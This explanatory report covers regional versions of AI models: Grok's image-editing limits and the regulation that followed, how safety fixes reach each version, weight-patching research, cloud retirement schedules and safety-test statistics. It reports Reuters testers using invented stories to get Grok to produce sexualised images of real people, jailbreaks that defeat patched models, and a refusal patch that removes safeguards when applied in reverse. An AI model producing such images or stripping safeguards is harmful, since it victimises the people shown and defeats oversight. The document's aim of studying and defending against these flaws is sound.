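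### The limits on Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it by writing to its account on the social network X, in a chat window inside X, or through its own app and website. In late 2025 X let users ask Grok to edit photos that other people had posted, and many used it to undress the women and children in them. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok generated at least 23,000 child abuse images that users spread on X.

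X announced on January 14, 2026 that the Grok account would stop editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, in every country. X would also block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, through the account or in the chat window, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW. Separately, xAI limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, who are easier to identify.

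Someone in a country without such a law could therefore use the chat window to ask for a picture that the public account would refuse. The two limits on revealing images, as X worded them, did not cover Grok's own app or website. X did not list the countries where it applied the regional block, but TechSpot's *X has blocked Grok* names the UK as one.

Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK then tested Grok with fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating pictures, using made-up stories in which the people pictured hadn't consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. On January 27 and 28, it produced them for 29 of 43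 requests.

That is a drop from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything in between. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every request when the reporters gave them the same or nearly the same prompts.

Some of the reporters were in Britain, which had the block, and others were in a country where most of these images were probably legal. Comparing the two groups could have shown how well a regional safeguard worked, but the published results combine the two countries. One reporter in London got Grok to make an image of a male colleague in a bikini, so the British block either failed or didn't cover the way he was using Grok.

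The limits also seem to have protected men less than women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a male reporter who had Grok remove his clothes in images of himself in the app, on the website and in the chat window on X. He didn't have to pay, and the website didn't require an account.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that most of the user-generated Grok content it analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. But Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult content, so some of those images may have shown invented adults, whom the limits did not cover. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that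 explicit images were still on the platform, though some could have been old ones that nobody had removed.

### What regulators did about Grok

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California opened an investigation (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). On January 26, the EU announced its own investigation to determine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features in the EU (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*).

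The UK media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, but it could not do the same for images made in Grok's own app. The Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other, search results and pornography (Ofcom, 2026). An illegal image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic. Ofcom therefore had the least power over the same parts of Grok that X's announcement had left out. From February 6, a separate law made it a crime to create or request intimate images of people without their consent, but that law applies to the user.

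Ofcom still had not reached a decision in October. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports a fault in X's age checks that let some unverified accounts see pornography in certain conditions. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

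A Dutch court acted faster, banning X and xAI on March 26 from producing or distributing sexual images that undress people without their explicit permission. Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online abuse, had requested the ban. According to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*, the judge accepted that X had done some work on the problem but found it unclear whether the changes worked.

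Accounts of the Dutch court's ban on Grok's AI-generated undressing images differ on whether it depends on where the images are made and spread or on where the people shown in them live. *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes a ban on making and spreading such images in the Netherlands, which xAI could try to meet by blocking Dutch network addresses. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) describes a ban on sexual deepfakes of people who live in the Netherlands. Blocking Dutch users would not be enough to comply with that ban, because a user in Texas can upload a photo of a woman in Utrecht.

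Offlimits (2026), writing as the winning side, concludes that xAI is no longer allowed to offer the feature anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photos live. The reasoning is sound. When the victim is the person in the picture and not the user, a safeguard based on the user's location protects the wrong people. However, the penalty for ignoring the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, which a company of xAI's size could afford.

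The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December 2026, so X's promise to block these images wherever they are illegal should now apply more widely. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more rules or enforcement of the ones it has. The Reuters tests support her point, since users could get the images even in the UK.

### Harms from the safeguards themselves

Age prediction and message scanning both require a company to examine the behaviour or messages of very large numbers of people who have done nothing wrong, so the absence of these safeguards in a region may protect people's privacy.

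OpenAI guesses a user's age from what they talk about and when. Users who object can stop the prediction by verifying their age with Persona, but this requires a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says it never receives either, and that Persona deletes them within seven days. IT Brief UK notes that critics still worry about misidentified users and about identity documents held by outside companies, some of which have had breaches. Teenagers may also learn to disguise their age, in which case the system would inconvenience adults without protecting the young people most determined to avoid it.

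The objections to message scanning are stronger, because people expect private messages to stay private. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, called scanning "warrantless, error-prone mass surveillance" in Euronews (2025). He told AFP he would prefer undercover police work against actual suspects and a systematic search for publicly accessible abuse images (CP24, *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026).

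The IWF replies that scanning is not mass surveillance, because the software only looks for matches with known signs of abuse and nobody reads a message unless the software flags it. Both descriptions are partly true, since the software checks everyone's files but people see very few of them.

Even a low error rate matters at this scale. LinkedIn alone processed 21 million images from the EU in 2022 under the exemption, according to EU Monitor. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, that would be 2,100 harmless images in a year. Matching against known images should produce far fewer errors than that, but classifying new abuse images is harder. A classifier could flag a photo of a child's rash that a father sends to a doctor, and the father might then have to explain himself to the police.

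Some protections need less information. The European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) describes an app that lets people prove their age to a website without sharing unnecessary personal data. If it works as intended, OpenAI could confirm that a ChatGPT user is an adult without analyzing their conversations. The Commission wants the app available by the end of 2026. For encrypted messages, the IWF proposes checking images on the user's device before the messaging app encrypts them. This leaves the encryption intact, but it is unlikely to satisfy people who object to any inspection of private messages.

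### When a missing safeguard is a deliberate choice

The most useful question about a missing safeguard is whether lawmakers or judges considered it and decided against it. European children lost a protection in December 2020 without any such decision. Even NCMEC, which was campaigning against the change, called it an unintended result of the directive, and lawmakers were already negotiating an exemption but failed to agree on one in time.

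The exclusion of encrypted messages in July 2026 was different because lawmakers had weighed child protection against private communication. The Parliament voted for it, France objected, and the member states accepted it to restore the rest. France's Constitutional Council made a similar choice when it struck down a ban on social media for under-15s, partly because the law did too little to protect privacy during age verification, according to Inside Privacy. The lapse in April was somewhere in between, since some lawmakers had privacy objections but the Parliament as a whole hadn't decided anything.

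The effect of a missing safeguard also depends on what other protections people have. While age prediction was delayed in Europe, a 15-year-old in Vienna who had given her real age lost little, but a classmate who had claimed to be 19 lost more. The delay was worthwhile for him only if OpenAI used the time to make the feature less intrusive or more accurate. OpenAI hasn't explained what it changed for Europe, so we can't tell whether it did.

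The case for leaving the safeguard out is much weaker for Grok. A company can refuse to undress a stranger in a photo without reading anyone's private messages or collecting identity documents. There is a free speech argument for allowing some edited pictures of real people, such as satire of politicians, and American lawmakers have mostly aimed their bans at nudity and explicit sex, which Reuters did not request. But a country that has no law against these images may never have considered them, and a company can still refuse to make them there.

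## How a safety fix reaches every version

When a company fixes a flaw in its main model, its other versions still have the flaw until the fix reaches them too. How long that takes depends mostly on which part of the product the company changed and who controls the computers that run each version.

### From report to retirement

In a hypothetical case, a company offers an AI assistant in several regional versions. A shopkeeper in Mombasa notices that the assistant will write convincing fake mobile money payment notices if she asks in Swahili, and she reports this.

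The company's staff first have to reproduce the problem. The shopkeeper probably can't see which version she has, so her report gives only the product's name. An engineer in California who tries the request on the newest version may get a refusal and close the case.

If the engineer reproduces the problem, the next step is to find its cause. The classifier may fail on Swahili text, in which case every version that uses it has the same flaw. Or retraining for the Kenyan market may have weakened the model's refusals, in which case only the Kenyan version is affected.

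Staff then make a fix and test it. The tests must show that fake notices are rarer and that the assistant still helps a shopkeeper check whether a notice is real. The company releases the fix, often to a small share of users first in case something breaks. Finally, the company retires the old snapshot by switching it off. Until then, anyone with access to it may still encounter the flaw.

The company needs only one report and one diagnosis, but it has to repeat the testing and release for each version that differs. With six regional versions, it may do that work six times. It will naturally start with the version with the most users.

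### Which fixes travel fastest

The times in this table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Fix | Time to make it | What is most likely to delay it in a region |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier or system prompt | Hours to weeks | Customers who run the model themselves, or a language the classifier handles badly |
| New post-training | Weeks | Repeated safety tests, local approval, customers who keep the old snapshot |
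| Replacement model | Months | All of these, plus a shortage of local computers |

A classifier that runs on the company's own servers can protect several snapshots at once, including old ones. Anthropic used this kind of fix after the June 2026 order and had it running within 19 days. A new line in the system prompt is just as quick to send out, but older models may follow it less reliably, so the company needs to test the new line on each snapshot.

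New post-training produces a new snapshot. If the company has already retrained a model for one country, it has to repeat that training on the new main snapshot or find a way to combine the two versions. If it sent the new snapshot as it is, that country would lose the local changes.

Replacing the model takes longest and changes the most. Companies may wait until the next model to fix a deep weakness, but updates can also make a model easier to attack on some topics, so a region's new model may fix one flaw and introduce another.

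Local approval can delay any fix that changes the weights. If a government approved only one version, the company may have to apply again before replacing it. The government could let the company release safety fixes before they are reviewed, but the company would then decide what counts as a safety fix.

Local hosting adds another step because the fix must also reach the local computers. Customers of the Emirati ChatGPT option, for example, can use only the models that OpenAI offers on computers in the UAE. If a ministry runs a model on its own machines, the developer can send an update but can't make the ministry install it.

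The size of the update is a smaller problem. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) describes a way to store only the compressed difference between two sets of weights. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference took up about 3 gigabytes, roughly a fifth of the full model, and loaded on top of the original in under a second.

Business customers often have good reasons to refuse an update. A hospital that has spent three months checking how a model summarises patient notes won't want the model to change overnight. If a model's weights are open, anyone with a copy of the old version can keep using it after the developer publishes a better one.

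### Counting who is exposed

A simple measure of exposure is the number of users multiplied by the days they go without the fix. For example, a company might fix its main version in 2 days and a regional version in 60.

| Version | Users | Days without the fix | User-days | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 100 million | 2 | 200 million | 62.5% |
| Regional | 2 million | 60 | 120 million | 37.5% |

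The regional version has about 2% of the users but accounts for 37.5% of the exposure to the flaw. A company that reported only how quickly it had fixed the flaw for the other 98% would leave out more than a third of the exposure.

A company can also use this measure to decide what to improve. Cutting the main version's wait from two days to one would save 100 million user-days, and so would cutting the regional wait from 60 days to 10. The second is probably easier, since halving a two-day wait may require people to work overnight, while a 60-day wait likely includes weeks when nobody is working on the problem.

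A count of user-days doesn't measure harm directly. A flaw in how the model discusses medicine could affect any user, whereas a jailbreak matters mainly when somebody tries to use it, and the victim may live in a different jurisdiction from the attacker. The count also gives every day equal weight, although the danger probably rises once attackers know about the flaw.

### Why announcing a fix can help attackers

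Attackers learn from the announcement of a fix that there was a flaw to find. With ordinary software, they compare the program before and after an update to see what changed, then attack machines that don't have the update. These attacks can keep working for a long time because owners are slow to install updates, as with many phones.

An attacker can do something similar with a model. If the release notes list better resistance to fake payment notices in Swahili, anyone with access to an older version knows to try such notices on it.

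Suppose the company in the table announces its fix on day 2 and attackers then try to exploit the flaw three times as often. Each of the regional version's remaining 58 days counts triple, so its weighted exposure is 2 million × (2 + 58 × 3), or 352 million. That is about 64% of the new total, although the regional version has only 2% of the users.

This is a reason to fix every version before announcing anything. But customers who run the model themselves can't install a fix they haven't heard about, and outside researchers can't check it. The developer could tell those customers privately first and publish the details later. That works less well for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't know who has them.

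### Patching the weights directly

A company may be able to add a fix to a regional model without retraining it. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues call this backporting when the fix comes from a newer version and goes into an older one, a term they borrow from software. The basic formula is:

patched variant = variant + λ × (fixed model − old model)

The subtraction gives the amount each weight changed when the company fixed its main model. The company then multiplies those changes by a number, λ (lambda), and adds them to the corresponding weights of the regional variant. When λ is 0 the variant stays as it was, at 1 it gets the full change, and above 1 it gets a larger change than the main model did.

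A toy model with only three weights shows the arithmetic:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Fixed model | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Fixed − old | 0 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Regional variant | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Patched, λ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Patched, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Patched, λ = 2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Local training raised the first weight from 1.0 to 1.4, and the patch does not change it. Local training also raised the third weight by 0.1, but at λ = 1 the patch lowers it by 0.2. This leaves the third weight below its value before local training, so the variant may lose some of what it learned. At λ = 2 the weight falls further. A stronger patch can therefore do more damage to the local adaptation, but a weaker one may not fix the flaw.

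The formula assumes that the second weight has the same effect in both models. This is plausible if both began as copies of one model and changed only slightly afterwards. If the company had trained them separately, similar behaviors could depend on different weights, and adding 0.5 to the second weight might affect the model's spelling instead of its refusals.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested how well changes carry over from one model version to another. They took the difference in Llama 3.1's weights before and after Meta's post-training and added it to the Llama 3.0 base model. The score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 55.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the 81.1% scored by Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.0. The patched model also followed instructions as well as Meta's. The addition required no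 further training, but the tests measured ability rather than safety.

The method failed when the versions were too far apart. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 2, and gave each the same extra training in mathematics. Applying the changes this training made in the last snapshot to the one just before it raised that snapshot's score from 64.5% to 72.9%, close to the 75.7% it reached through its own extra training. Applying the same changes to the three earlier snapshots slightly lowered their scores.

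Applying an old change to a new model was worse. The changes from the first snapshot cut the last snapshot's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. All five snapshots had the same ancestor, so shared ancestry alone is not enough for a transfer to work. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models are "linearly connected", meaning roughly that a blend of their weights in any proportion still works well. The early snapshots were also much weaker at mathematics, which may be another reason they gained nothing.

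A company could also do the opposite and move the localisation onto the fixed model. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 on Turkish and added the resulting changes to the post-trained Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the Turkish Llama 3.0. The method also helped with Malagasy but not with Sinhala, which Llama 3.1 already handled better than the Llama 3.0 trained on Sinhala. This may be the better option for a regional version because users would also get the new model's other improvements. The company would still need to check that the language changes hadn't weakened the new model's refusals.

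Versions with different designs need more work because their weights don't match up one to one. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes a method for moving fine-tuning between versions without retraining. If one version has more layers than the other, the paper suggests removing layers from the larger model or repeating the last layer of the smaller one. It also warns developers to keep checking for errors after these updates.

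### How well safety patches have worked

Researchers have built several safety patches and tested them mostly on small open-weight models retrained for another purpose. None of the tests described here involved a company's regional product, but they are still relevant because retraining a model for a country can weaken its refusals in the same way as retraining it for medicine.

*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a safe model and trains a copy of it to give harmful answers. Subtracting the harmful copy from the safe model gives a patch that should push other models towards refusing. It then weakens the patch in the layers where it overlaps most with what the model being patched has learned. The company doesn't need that model's training data, so the method would be useful if a local partner had done the retraining and wouldn't share the data.

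The patch was tested on three versions of Llama 3 that others had retrained for programming, mathematics and medicine. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer fell from 80% to 3% for the programming model, from 47% to 1% for the mathematics model, and from 8% to under 1% for the medical model. This form of the patch also lowered the models' scores on their specialist tasks by about two to four percentage points. A form that changed different layers lowered them less.

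The results were weaker on a Mistral model, where the unsafe rate fell from 65% to 15%. They were also weaker against some jailbreaks. When the attacker misrepresented the purpose of a request, the patched programming and mathematics models still gave unsafe answers 25% to 45% of the time. Increasing the strength helped only up to a point, after which the programming model became less useful and its unsafe rate started to rise again.

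In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make a patch that needs no adjustment for each model. They simulated harmful retraining and trained the patch to restore refusals at every stage of that retraining, while keeping the model good at ordinary tasks. They tested it on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 9 billion.

After retraining on purely harmful examples, the two models gave safe answers to between 2% and 18% of harmful requests without the patch. With it, they gave safe answers to 100%, rounded to the nearest percentage point. When the retraining mixed harmful examples with useful ones, the patched models gave safe answers at least 94% of the time, and their accuracy on the useful task stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' accuracy.

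TRACE also shows that with an older method, RESTA, a strength setting that makes one model safer can make another much less accurate. Li and colleagues used the same setting for two models. Raising it increased the safety rate of a model retrained on harmful data from 10.5% to 74.4%, but reduced the accuracy of a model retrained to summarise conversations from 50.4% to 6.3%. A company that applied one strong patch to every regional version could therefore make some of them unusable.

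EnchTable did much worse in these tests than in its own paper. On the largest of the harmful datasets, the patched models were safe only 10% of the time for Llama and 4% for Qwen. Two of EnchTable's designers also worked on TRACE, so hostility to a rival method is unlikely to explain the gap. The models in the TRACE tests had been deliberately trained to be harmful, while those in the EnchTable paper had mostly lost their refusals as a side effect of learning something else. Localisation normally resembles the training in the EnchTable paper.

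Li and colleagues trained their patch to refuse, and left for later work both borderline requests and attacks designed to defeat it. They tested accuracy on summaries, database queries and mathematics problems, which wouldn't show whether a patched model had started refusing to tell a woman what to do about heavy bleeding.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured unnecessary refusals. To build their patch, they compare a safe model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and find the direction in which it differs. They then make a small change to the weights that strengthens that direction, rather than subtracting one model from another. They tested the patch on models that third parties had retrained and published. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

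| Models retrained from | Safety, before and after the patch | Willingness to answer harmless requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 50.9, 59.3 | 30.0, 27.9 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 64.7, 68.2 | 26.3, 24.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 66.0, 67.2 | 31.3, 26.9 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 52.7, 58.3 | 41.1, 33.5 |

Safety improved modestly, and every group became more likely to refuse harmless requests. For the largest models, willingness to answer fell more than safety improved. The size of these changes is uncertain, because all three judge models agreed on only 22% of the answers.

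The patch also made some models worse, which the averages don't show. Three of the small Llama models scored one to two points lower overall. One of them was Vikhr, an adaptation for Russian and so one of the models most like a regional version. Han and Takahashi got a small overall gain for Vikhr by choosing different harmless requests when they built the patch. A company could make the same kind of adjustment, but only if it tested the patched version.

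A patch that strengthens refusals can also weaken them if someone applies it in reverse, with a negative λ. Han and Takahashi therefore recommend controlling who gets such patches. A leaked patch may not add much danger for an open-weight model, since attackers can already remove refusals with a little retraining. It would be more useful to someone who had stolen a closed model's weights.

These experiments mainly restored refusals that a model had lost, which is a different task from fixing a newly discovered jailbreak. A patch that passes a general test of harmful requests may have no effect on that jailbreak. For now, a weight patch seems most useful as a quick first repair to a closely related version, with the company then testing the patched version as it would any other new snapshot.

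### How cloud providers retire old versions

Many businesses rent models through a cloud provider, whose schedule determines how long they can use an old version. These schedules are public and are some of the best evidence of how versions change from region to region.

Microsoft doesn't change a model's weights after general release on its Azure cloud. It repairs security flaws in the software that runs the model, but these repairs don't change the model's answers. A fix that changes the weights therefore has to be released as a new version, and customers have to switch to it.

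Azure customers who need their data to stay in one region tend to get new versions last. Microsoft releases a model first through a global service that can send requests to any region, then for multi-region zones, and finally for single regions as older models retire and free up computers. GPT-5.1, for example, has a version date of November 13, 2025, but it wasn't available through the standard single-region service until more than four months later, when Microsoft retired two 2024 versions of GPT-4o there on March 31, 2026. Customers in seven American regions and one Swedish region then moved to GPT-5.1 automatically.

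A generally available model normally stays on Azure for 18 months and closes to new customers after 12. Its replacement arrives in the global service about 90 days before the old version retires, but only about 30 days before in regions where customers have reserved computers. Customers with reserved computers must switch to the new version themselves. Others can upgrade early, upgrade when the old version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case their service stops at retirement.

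Customised versions last longer than standard ones. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft planned to retire the standard GPT-4.1 in October 2026 but to keep running customers' fine-tuned versions until October 2027. Users of a version adapted for a local market could therefore still be on the old weights a year after the standard model was retired.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has retired the same model on quite different dates in different regions. The dates, all in 2026, come from its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* schedule and an earlier edition, *Model lifecycle*, published in May.

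| Model | Earliest listed retirement | Latest listed retirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | September 10, in regions including London, Frankfurt and Tokyo | November 27, in central Canada | 78 days |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | July 30, in regions including Paris, Seoul and Tokyo | November 27, in central Canada | 120 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 1, in Zurich | November 13, in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore | 165 days |

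Claude 3 Sonnet stayed available in London until November 13, as it did in Mumbai and São Paulo, so the schedule does not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. The dates can also change. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, AWS told customers in October 2025 to move off Claude 3.7 Sonnet by April 28, 2026, but the later schedule kept it available in Mumbai and London until November 13.

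A late date shows only that existing customers could still use the model, not how many did. AWS blocks new customers once a model enters its final period, and existing ones may lose access after 15 days without using it. The region is also where the model runs, and its users may live elsewhere. For example, an app running on a server in Mumbai could have customers in Nairobi.

Providers may retire newer models more uniformly across regions. AWS has set a single date, April 8, 2027, for retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 31 regions on its list. Google Cloud typically sets a retirement date when it releases a stable model, and blocks new access one month before that date, but in May 2026 it had announced no date for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* gave October 16 as the new retirement date for three Gemini 2.5 models.

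The providers differ most in what happens on the day a model is retired. Azure automatically moves many customers to the replacement, which keeps their apps working but gives them a model they may not have tested. On AWS, requests to the old model fail until the customer changes the app. This is safer if the replacement behaves badly in the customer's product, but an app that stops working can hurt people who rely on it. AWS also allows private arrangements for continued access, so an officially retired model may still be running for some customers.

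These schedules give customers time to prepare, but a serious flaw may require a faster response. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early, with shorter notice, over a security or compliance problem. AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy for models launched since September 7, 2026 normally gives six months' notice, or 45 days for some models. For one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, it follows OpenAI's terms, which include exceptions for safety. Retiring a model within a day would close the patch gap, but it could leave a hospital or a bank without a replacement. Blocking the dangerous requests with a classifier while customers switch models would usually do less damage.

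### Whether regulators hear about a flaw elsewhere

A regulator could press a company to fix a regional version, but only if it knew about the flaw. California, New York and the EU each have rules on reporting serious incidents with the most powerful models.

| | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent cases an appropriate authority such as the police |
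| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The state government |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents. The Code gives them, for example, two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health.

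These deadlines apply to incidents, and most flaws never become incidents. Under California's law, incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The shopkeeper's discovery about fake payment notices would not qualify, and neither would most jailbreaks that a researcher reports before anyone has used them, although a warning at that stage would help other regions most.

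An older regional version may also have been trained with too little computing power for the rules to apply. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. California's law could therefore require a company to report an incident with its newest model but not the same incident with the smaller model it still offers elsewhere.

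A company that operates in all three places may have to report a serious enough incident to the authorities in each. Those authorities are less likely to learn of it from one another. California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary, which will be anonymized and too late to help with a particular fix. The AI Act allows the European Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement, but doesn't require it to.

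A regulator in Kenya would have to rely on Kenyan law, the company's goodwill or the news to learn about a flaw. Some governments get better access to this information through private promises, such as Anthropic's commitment after the June order to notify the US government promptly of serious jailbreaks. The US government could then know about a flaw weeks before the government of a country where people are still using the flawed version. Even a short notice to each affected country would help if it listed the flawed versions and the date each would be fixed.

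## Whether test results for one version hold for another

When a company changes a model for one country, it has to decide which earlier safety test results still apply. Repeating every test is expensive, particularly for a small market, but a company that repeats none is trusting that the change affected nothing important.

A safety test measures how one snapshot of a model, running with certain safeguards, responds to certain inputs. For a version that differs in any way, the result is only a prediction. That prediction is very reliable if the only difference is a redesigned billing page, which won't affect how the model answers questions about explosives. It is much less reliable if the tests were in English and the new version was retrained in another language.

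A hypothetical company adapts its assistant for Latvia by training it further on Latvian conversations and letting it search the country's public registers. It keeps the classifier it uses everywhere else. Before the change, testers asked the assistant 3,000 times for help breaking into someone's email account, and it never helped.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

If the original fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of no failures in 3,000 attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer.

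| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 0.1% could still mean 1,000 harmful answers for every million such requests. The limit also holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would try. If the testers had 30 ideas and reworded each one 100 times, the rewordings of each idea might all succeed or all fail. In that case the test would amount to 30 trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%.

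This applies only to the original version. The calculation gives no limit for the Latvian version until somebody tests it. The company may have good reasons to think the two versions behave alike, but it also needs evidence, and the most direct evidence is a comparison of the two.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

The company gives both versions the same 1,000 harmful requests in Latvian, so any difference in the results comes from the version, not the language.

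| | Original answers safely | Original fails |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian version answers safely | 965 | 3 |
| Latvian version fails | 12 | 20 |

The Latvian version fails on 32 prompts and the original on 23, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. To find out whether this could be chance, the company looks only at the 15 prompts on which the versions disagree. If neither version were worse, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is about 0.035. (Statisticians call this an exact McNemar test.)

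The Latvian version is statistically significantly worse at the usual 5% level, but the data are consistent with a gap of anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

Using the same prompts for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If the company had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 prompts and got the same totals, *p* would have been about 0.22, and the company might have concluded that nothing had changed.

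Models usually answer with some randomness, so even testing the same version twice would give different results on some prompts. The evidence of a change is therefore the uneven split of the 15 disagreements, not the disagreements themselves. A company that also compares 20 topics at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm, and it can check any alarm with new prompts.

A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally safe. If the versions' results differ on fewer than six prompts, this significance test can't reach the 5% level, even if all the differences favor the same version. A company with only 100 prompts would probably see one or two differences and learn almost nothing. It would do better to decide beforehand how much worse a regional version may be, such as half a percentage point, and keep testing until it can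 rule out a larger difference.

### When equal failure rates hide different failures

Now suppose that, of the 30 prompts on which only one version fails, the original fails on 15 and the Latvian version on the other 15. Their overall failure rates are identical, but most people would call the Latvian version more dangerous if its 15 extra failures concerned how to get into a former partner's phone and the original's all concerned pirated films.

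*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a joint test by national AI safety institutes. Canadian testers compared two models' answers in Cantonese and English. The models failed only in Cantonese about as often as they failed only in English, so the total failure rates did not differ significantly between the languages. Yet most of the mismatches arose because the models had given genuinely different answers in the two languages.

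The comparisons of Gemma and Fable versions also showed that successive models were weak on different topics. A company that wants to apply one version's test results to another therefore needs to read the individual cases where the two versions' results differ, as well as compare the total scores.

### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains some of the most detailed rules on reusing safety results. It addresses systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An error in a medical answer given in Latvian would not normally count as a systemic risk.

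A company that signs the Code must redo its assessment if its reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. One of the Code's examples is a model whose abilities or tendencies "have changed or will change materially, such as through further post-training". If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

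The Code reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have had a full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions for each risk.

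| Condition | The Latvian version |
|---|---|
| The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm | Probably met for biological weapons, but less clearly for manipulation, because public registers could help a user choose targets |
| Its benchmark scores are "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin | Probably met, since training in Latvian shouldn't improve its hacking skills |
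| It has no known difference "reasonably foreseen to result in a material increase in the systemic risk" | Doubtful if the 12 new failures include help with serious cyberattacks |

A model that meets the conditions doesn't need testing by independent outside experts, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. The exemption could save the company a lot of work on the Latvian version.

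The benchmark condition covers general capabilities and capabilities specific to each risk, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A version that refused half as many requests as the original could therefore get the same scores. The condition on known differences should catch the change, but only if the company has looked for it. Under the Code, companies should allow a wide safety margin when they lack information, so a careful company would test refusals in Latvian before claiming the exemption, but a less careful one could skip the tests and truthfully report that it knew of no difference.

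Small regional versions may also get less attention because of how the Code defines a model. Under the Code, one model can have many versions, including some with different safeguards. When assessing risk, companies must consider the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and the most widely used. An old snapshot that only one small country uses is neither, although the Code's list isn't exhaustive.

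The rules also cover models on the EU market. If the company had made its regional version for Moldova, which is outside the EU, the Code might not have required it to assess that version at all.

### When a modified model counts as new

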